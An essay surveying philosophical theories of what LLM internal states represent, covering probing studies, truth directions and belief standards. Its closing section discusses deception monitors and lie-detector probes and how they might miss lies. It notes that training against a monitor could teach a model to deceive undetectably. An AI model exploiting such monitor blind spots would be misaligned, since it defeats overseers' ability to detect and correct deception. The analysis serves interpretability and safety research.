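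The best-known argument against the city comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who in 2020 imagined a very clever octopus. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses their story to set out the problem. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages by telegraph. The octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then breaks the connection and replies in place of one of them. It can answer a message about coconuts sensibly, but it has no way of connecting the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think a model that learns only from text is in the same position. (Many current models also process images, which connects them more directly with what they describe, but most of the relevant experiments use text alone.)

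### What the states covary with

On an informational theory, what a state represents depends on what it covaries with. Suppose a "coconut" state is active in 98% of passages containing that word and in hardly any others, and that the writer has a coconut nearby in 5% of those passages. If the strongest correlation fixes content, the state represents the word. Williams considers the reply that the state correlates with the word and the word correlates with coconuts. But the correlation between the word and coconuts is weak, because people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary.

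The word "France" isn't a very good candidate either, because the "France" direction in Claude helped the model answer questions about a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre but never named the country. Such a state probably covaries best with text about France, whatever its wording.

The case that a model's states carry information about the city is stronger for lasting facts. Paris's location, unlike whether the writer has a coconut, stays the same from one passage to the next, and it affects what people write about the city. If Paris were on the Mediterranean, the texts would be different, and so presumably would the model's states. A state can therefore carry information about where Paris is while carrying almost none about whether the writer is there. But it also carries information about where people *say* Paris is, and we can't tell from correlation alone which of these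 it represents.

### What training selects for

Teleosemantic theories need a process that gives states functions, and training is an obvious candidate. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein compare training to natural selection. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to last, much like traits that help animals survive.

It is harder to say which functions training supplies. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token of existing texts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Patrick Butlin doubted that pre-training could make a model's outputs meaningful, since the task concerns only relations within language. Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point instead to later training, in which people compare pairs of answers,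 a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. If people prefer true answers, this training favours answers that fit the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that some prompts set a standard of correctness that goes beyond predicting the next token.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that a model is also a number cruncher. We call it a predictor because its training rewarded prediction, and the paper argues that the same kind of reasoning should lead us to describe it as more than a predictor.

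Even pre-training might be enough to give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, say that sceptics confuse a system's goal with the way it achieves that goal. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A model might likewise keep track of where Paris is because this helps it predict what people will write. One of its states would then have the function of tracking a city, even though the function of the whole model is prediction.

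This is possible, but the state might help only because it matches what people write about Paris. The two explanations are hard to separate because most of what people write about where Paris is is true. Later training doesn't fully separate them either, since human judges can reward only what seems true to them. If most judges share a misconception, training will favour answers that repeat it, and one could say that the model's function is to agree with the judges. Developers can avoid human judges by training on problems with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, but the answers to most questions people ask are harder to check.

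### When a correspondence counts

Structural theories seem better suited to the octopus, because a pattern of relations could match the world without direct contact with it. Williams notes that words for similar colours produce similar activations in some language models, so the relations among the activations partly match those among the colours. But such matches are easy to find, as the macaque example showed.

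Williams therefore adopts Shea's two conditions, under the names "causal sensitivity" and "success relevance". The first requires later processing to respond to the relation among the internal states, and the second requires the system to do better at its task because that relation matches the external one.

For the first condition, Williams cites an experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues on questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the models seemed to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a vector. Adding the same vector in prompts about other countries tended to promote the right capital, for example "Beijing" for China. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism. Still, the experiment suggests that the relation between a country's vector and its capital's vector affects what these models do.

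Success relevance is harder to show because the internal relations may match both the real relation between countries and capitals and the pattern of which country and city names occur together in text. Williams suggests testing these separately where they diverge. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust the activations to fit the true capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word pattern more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

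What counts as helping depends on the model's training. For a model with only pre-training, Williams would measure whether the actual continuations of texts become more probable, and for one also trained to give accurate answers, whether its answers become more accurate. The states represent countries and cities if their fit with the true capitals matters more to that result, and facts about language if their fit with the word pattern does. A model with only pre-training could still pass the test for representing cities, if getting the real capitals right is a step in predicting text.

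### Maps of places and dates

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could recover the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of people and events, from Llama-2's activations. They took this as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated part of the analysis with static word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear with. A word's vector is the same in every sentence, and no network processes the place name.

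The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For places, the word vectors scored between 0.50 and 0.59, and Barenholtz's probes of a Llama-2 model scored about 0.88. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, scored 0.79. Half of the guesses from the Llama-2 probes fell within about 760 km of the right place, while half of those from the article vectors fell within 2,450 km.

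Llama-2 is clearly better, but most of its advantage comes from getting the country right. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country would score about 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions for latitude correlated with the truth at only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for word vectors. Within centuries, hardly any representation could put historical figures in order. When Barenholtz also trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth, every representation did worse than guessing the average. With Oceania left out of training, Llama-2's typical error in longitude was 148 degrees.

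The word vectors even contain clues to location that have nothing to do with maps. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and names of western places are closer to words for American universities. A probe can use these clues to tell east from west.

Barenholtz found something similar for emotions, using stories written for a replication of the experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues. Although the stories never named the emotion, averaged word vectors identified the right one of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance. So a probe's success on stories that avoid the word "desperate" is weak evidence that a model represents desperation. The Tylenol test is better evidence because only the dose changed. Barenholtz's comparison does not cover the steering experiments.

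It doesn't follow that the maps are only about words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such maps form. They assume that how often two words occur together depends on the distance *d* between the things they stand for, such as the number of months between March and June:

P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) P(*j*) C(*d*),

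where C(*d*) is larger for things that are closer together. They prove that word vectors trained on text like this will put the months in a circle, with month *m* at a position proportional to

(cos(2π*m*/12), sin(2π*m*/12)).

Researchers found that the months form a circle in word vectors and in a language model. The circle remained in the word vectors even when they deleted the data on which months occur together. The order of the months could still be recovered from other words, since "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. The time of year affects so many words that it leaves a strong pattern in the text.

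These two papers are compatible. Barenholtz shows that a probe can find a map even when there is no evidence that a model uses one, and Karkada and colleagues show that the text contains a map because of how the world is arranged. The circle of months is therefore not a coincidence, but we still need to know which correspondence helps the model before we can decide whether its states are about seasons or only about seasonal words.

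A 2023 experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues comes closest to Williams's test. They pushed activations away from the values a probe associated with a city's true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that Chen's team didn't compare this with disrupting the word pattern, and that they used accuracy, rather than the probability of the answers, to score models that had only been pre-trained. The result makes it likely that the models use something related to location, though that something could still be a fact about text.

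### Continuing a false text well

A model that continues a flat-earther's blog post well writes something false, but it may not have misrepresented anything. One speaker in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpretability, says the model is doing a good job by its own standards. On this view, the sentence it writes is false only for the people who read it, like a false sentence in an encyclopedia.

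A commenter on the dialogue suggests that we can find errors by looking at predictions. Someone who takes a cow for a horse at night is mistaken if they expect a torch to reveal a horse. This works for some of a language model's errors. If a model treats "Jordan" in a sports report as the country, it will predict the wrong next words. But this method doesn't reveal an error in the flat-earth case, because the prediction was right.

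The best answer is to look for the error in the internal states, not in the sentence. A model could represent that the earth is round, represent that this author thinks otherwise, and combine the two to predict the next sentence, without either state being wrong. But if the first state's function was to track the shape of the earth and it represented the earth as flat, it would be wrong even while it helped the model predict this author. Williams describes a similar model, which starts from the real capitals and departs from them when the text seems to come from someone bad at geography.

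It is hard to show that a state has that function. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. If the task determines what the state represents, the same state is false under the first description of the task and true under the second.

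Considering the model's training helps, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose later training rewards accurate answers and leaves the state for Warsaw almost unchanged. On a theory that ties content to training, the state may now be about a city when it used to be about a pattern of words. Shea accepts something similar about Swampman, whose states acquire content as he learns. The change is stranger in the model's case because the later training may have affected only how the model talks to users. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the possibility that asking about content makes no sense apart from a task. If so, the model's "Paris" state may mean different things in different uses of the model.

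### What would count as a belief

Concepts can't be true or false on their own. "Paris" isn't an error, but "Paris is in Spain" is. Researchers who want to detect lies therefore look for states that mark whole statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that such a state must meet to count as something like a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

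- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the answer, the state should usually be right.
- Coherence: if the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. Rewording a statement shouldn't matter.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and everything else.
- Use: the model should use the state in deciding what to write.

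Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because researchers have to train probes on uncontroversial statements. Nearly every true statement in such a collection is also easy to verify online and, as Herrmann and Levinstein say, believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected either of those properties could be mistaken for one that detected truth. Coherence can be tested without knowing the right answers, since a model should give "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "it is odd" probabilities that add up to 1 whichever is true. But coherence doesn't show that a probe detects truth either, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

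Negation was what defeated Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes. Their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Later work suggests a reason. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. On a model due to Lennart Bürger and colleagues, the part of the activation that depends on truth is roughly

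τ*t*_G + τ*p* *t*_P,

where *t*_G works for all statements and *t*_P is reversed by negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements may learn the sum *t*_G + *t*_P. If the two directions are at right angles, its score for a negated statement is

τ(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²),

which has the wrong sign whenever *t*_P is longer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that at layer 7 *t*_P explained about 38% of the variation connected with truth and *t*_G only about 10%. The order reversed by the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues' own classifier, which allows for negation, was 94% accurate at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes this to show that the model determines whether a statement is true by its early to middle layers. Not every model has a consistent truth direction, however. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth*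 (2025), more capable models are more likely to have one.

Even a probe that handles negation may not detect truth in the ordinary sense. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes what models encode as consistency with the majority of their training examples. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on invented facts, and truth probes then tended to classify those facts as true, strongly in multiple-choice questions and more moderately in conversations. We should expect this result if the probes detect what the model believes, because a person who reads only false reports will believe them, but also if the probes detect claims that appear in its training texts.

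*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) makes the second reading a little less likely. It used statements that people in some past era believed and statements they rejected. The direction separating the two groups was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so truth probes don't simply detect that somebody has believed a claim. They might still detect what most people say today.

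The general case for beliefs in language models has become stronger. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was only moderate, and directions were consistent across subjects when the training data were diverse. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) mention in *Deflating Deflationism* that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though they know it was Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues think we may ascribe beliefs to chatbots under certain conditions, as long as we don't mean anything as demanding as conscious experience.

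### Chalmers's programme

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that interpretability researchers should look for beliefs and desires as well as concepts. This requires finding both which propositions a system represents and what attitude it takes to them. If the concepts "poison", "tea" and "user" are all active in a model, it may be warning the user about poisoned tea or planning to poison the user. Even if we know that the model represents the proposition that the user will drink the poison, it might expect this, want it or only suppose it for a story. Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, such as a belief someone is thinking about now, from dispositional ones, such as a belief about Paris that a person still holds while asleep.

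It is hard to find out how a network combines concepts. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models sentences such as "Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos", and found that the activations for "Bob" and "Peru" share an added vector that works like a matching label. Probes can use these labels to recover who lives where. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that thoughts need parts combined into a whole, would probably say that two labelled concepts aren't yet a thought. But if changing the labels makes the model answer that Bob lives in Laos, the model has something that functions at least partly as a proposition.

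Dispositional beliefs face an older objection. In 1990, Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a small network to classify sixteen simple statements as true or false. The same weights stored all sixteen, so no separate state corresponded to any one of them. They concluded that if people's memories work like this, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. The Eiffel Tower edit weakens the objection for some facts, since it usually left unrelated answers unchanged. But probably not all the facts stored in a model are as easy to separate.

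### What a monitor's label commits its user to

When a monitor flags a conversation for "deception", the label may mean less than the word suggests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and counts any answer that contradicts this belief as a lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther is lying, even if the user asked it to play the part. We would ordinarily call this deception only if the model were also trying to mislead someone.

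Many uses of a monitor don't depend on which definition is right. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve deception, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It flags 90 deceptive conversations and 999 others. A safety team can read 1,089 conversations far more easily than 100,000, and it doesn't matter to them whether the monitor detects an intention to deceive or something that usually accompanies one. But only about 8% of the flagged conversations are deceptive, so a flag alone is a poor reason to say the model lied.

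*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained a probe to predict a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. The probe was right 88% of the time, and a control with random labels did no better than chance. Someone could use the probe to save time by stopping the model once its answer was settled, without deciding whether the probe detects a belief.

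| Use of the monitor | What has to be true | Does it need a settled content? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing conversations for people to read | Deception is more common among flagged conversations | No |
| Asking an expert when "uncertainty" is high | The model makes more mistakes when the reading is high | No |
| Trusting a model in a new setting because nothing was flagged | The monitor would also respond to deception there | Not strictly, but we need to know what the correlation depends on |
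| Saying that a model knew its answer was false | The state represents the answer as false, and not just as unusual or unpopular | Yes |

The third use is the most dangerous, because it can look like the first. A probe that detects what people commonly say may be very good at finding ordinary lies, because most lies contradict common knowledge. But it could miss a lie that repeats a popular misconception, or flag a true answer that most people would reject. Training a model to avoid being flagged might also teach it to deceive people in ways the probe doesn't detect.

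"Uncertainty" is ambiguous in a similar way. A model's uncertainty may be about whether to write "sofa" or "couch", and not about which piece of furniture it is describing. If high uncertainty readings go with wrong answers, a hospital can use them to decide which diagnoses a doctor should check first. But before telling a patient that the model doubts the diagnosis, the hospital would need evidence that the reading is about the disease and not the wording.
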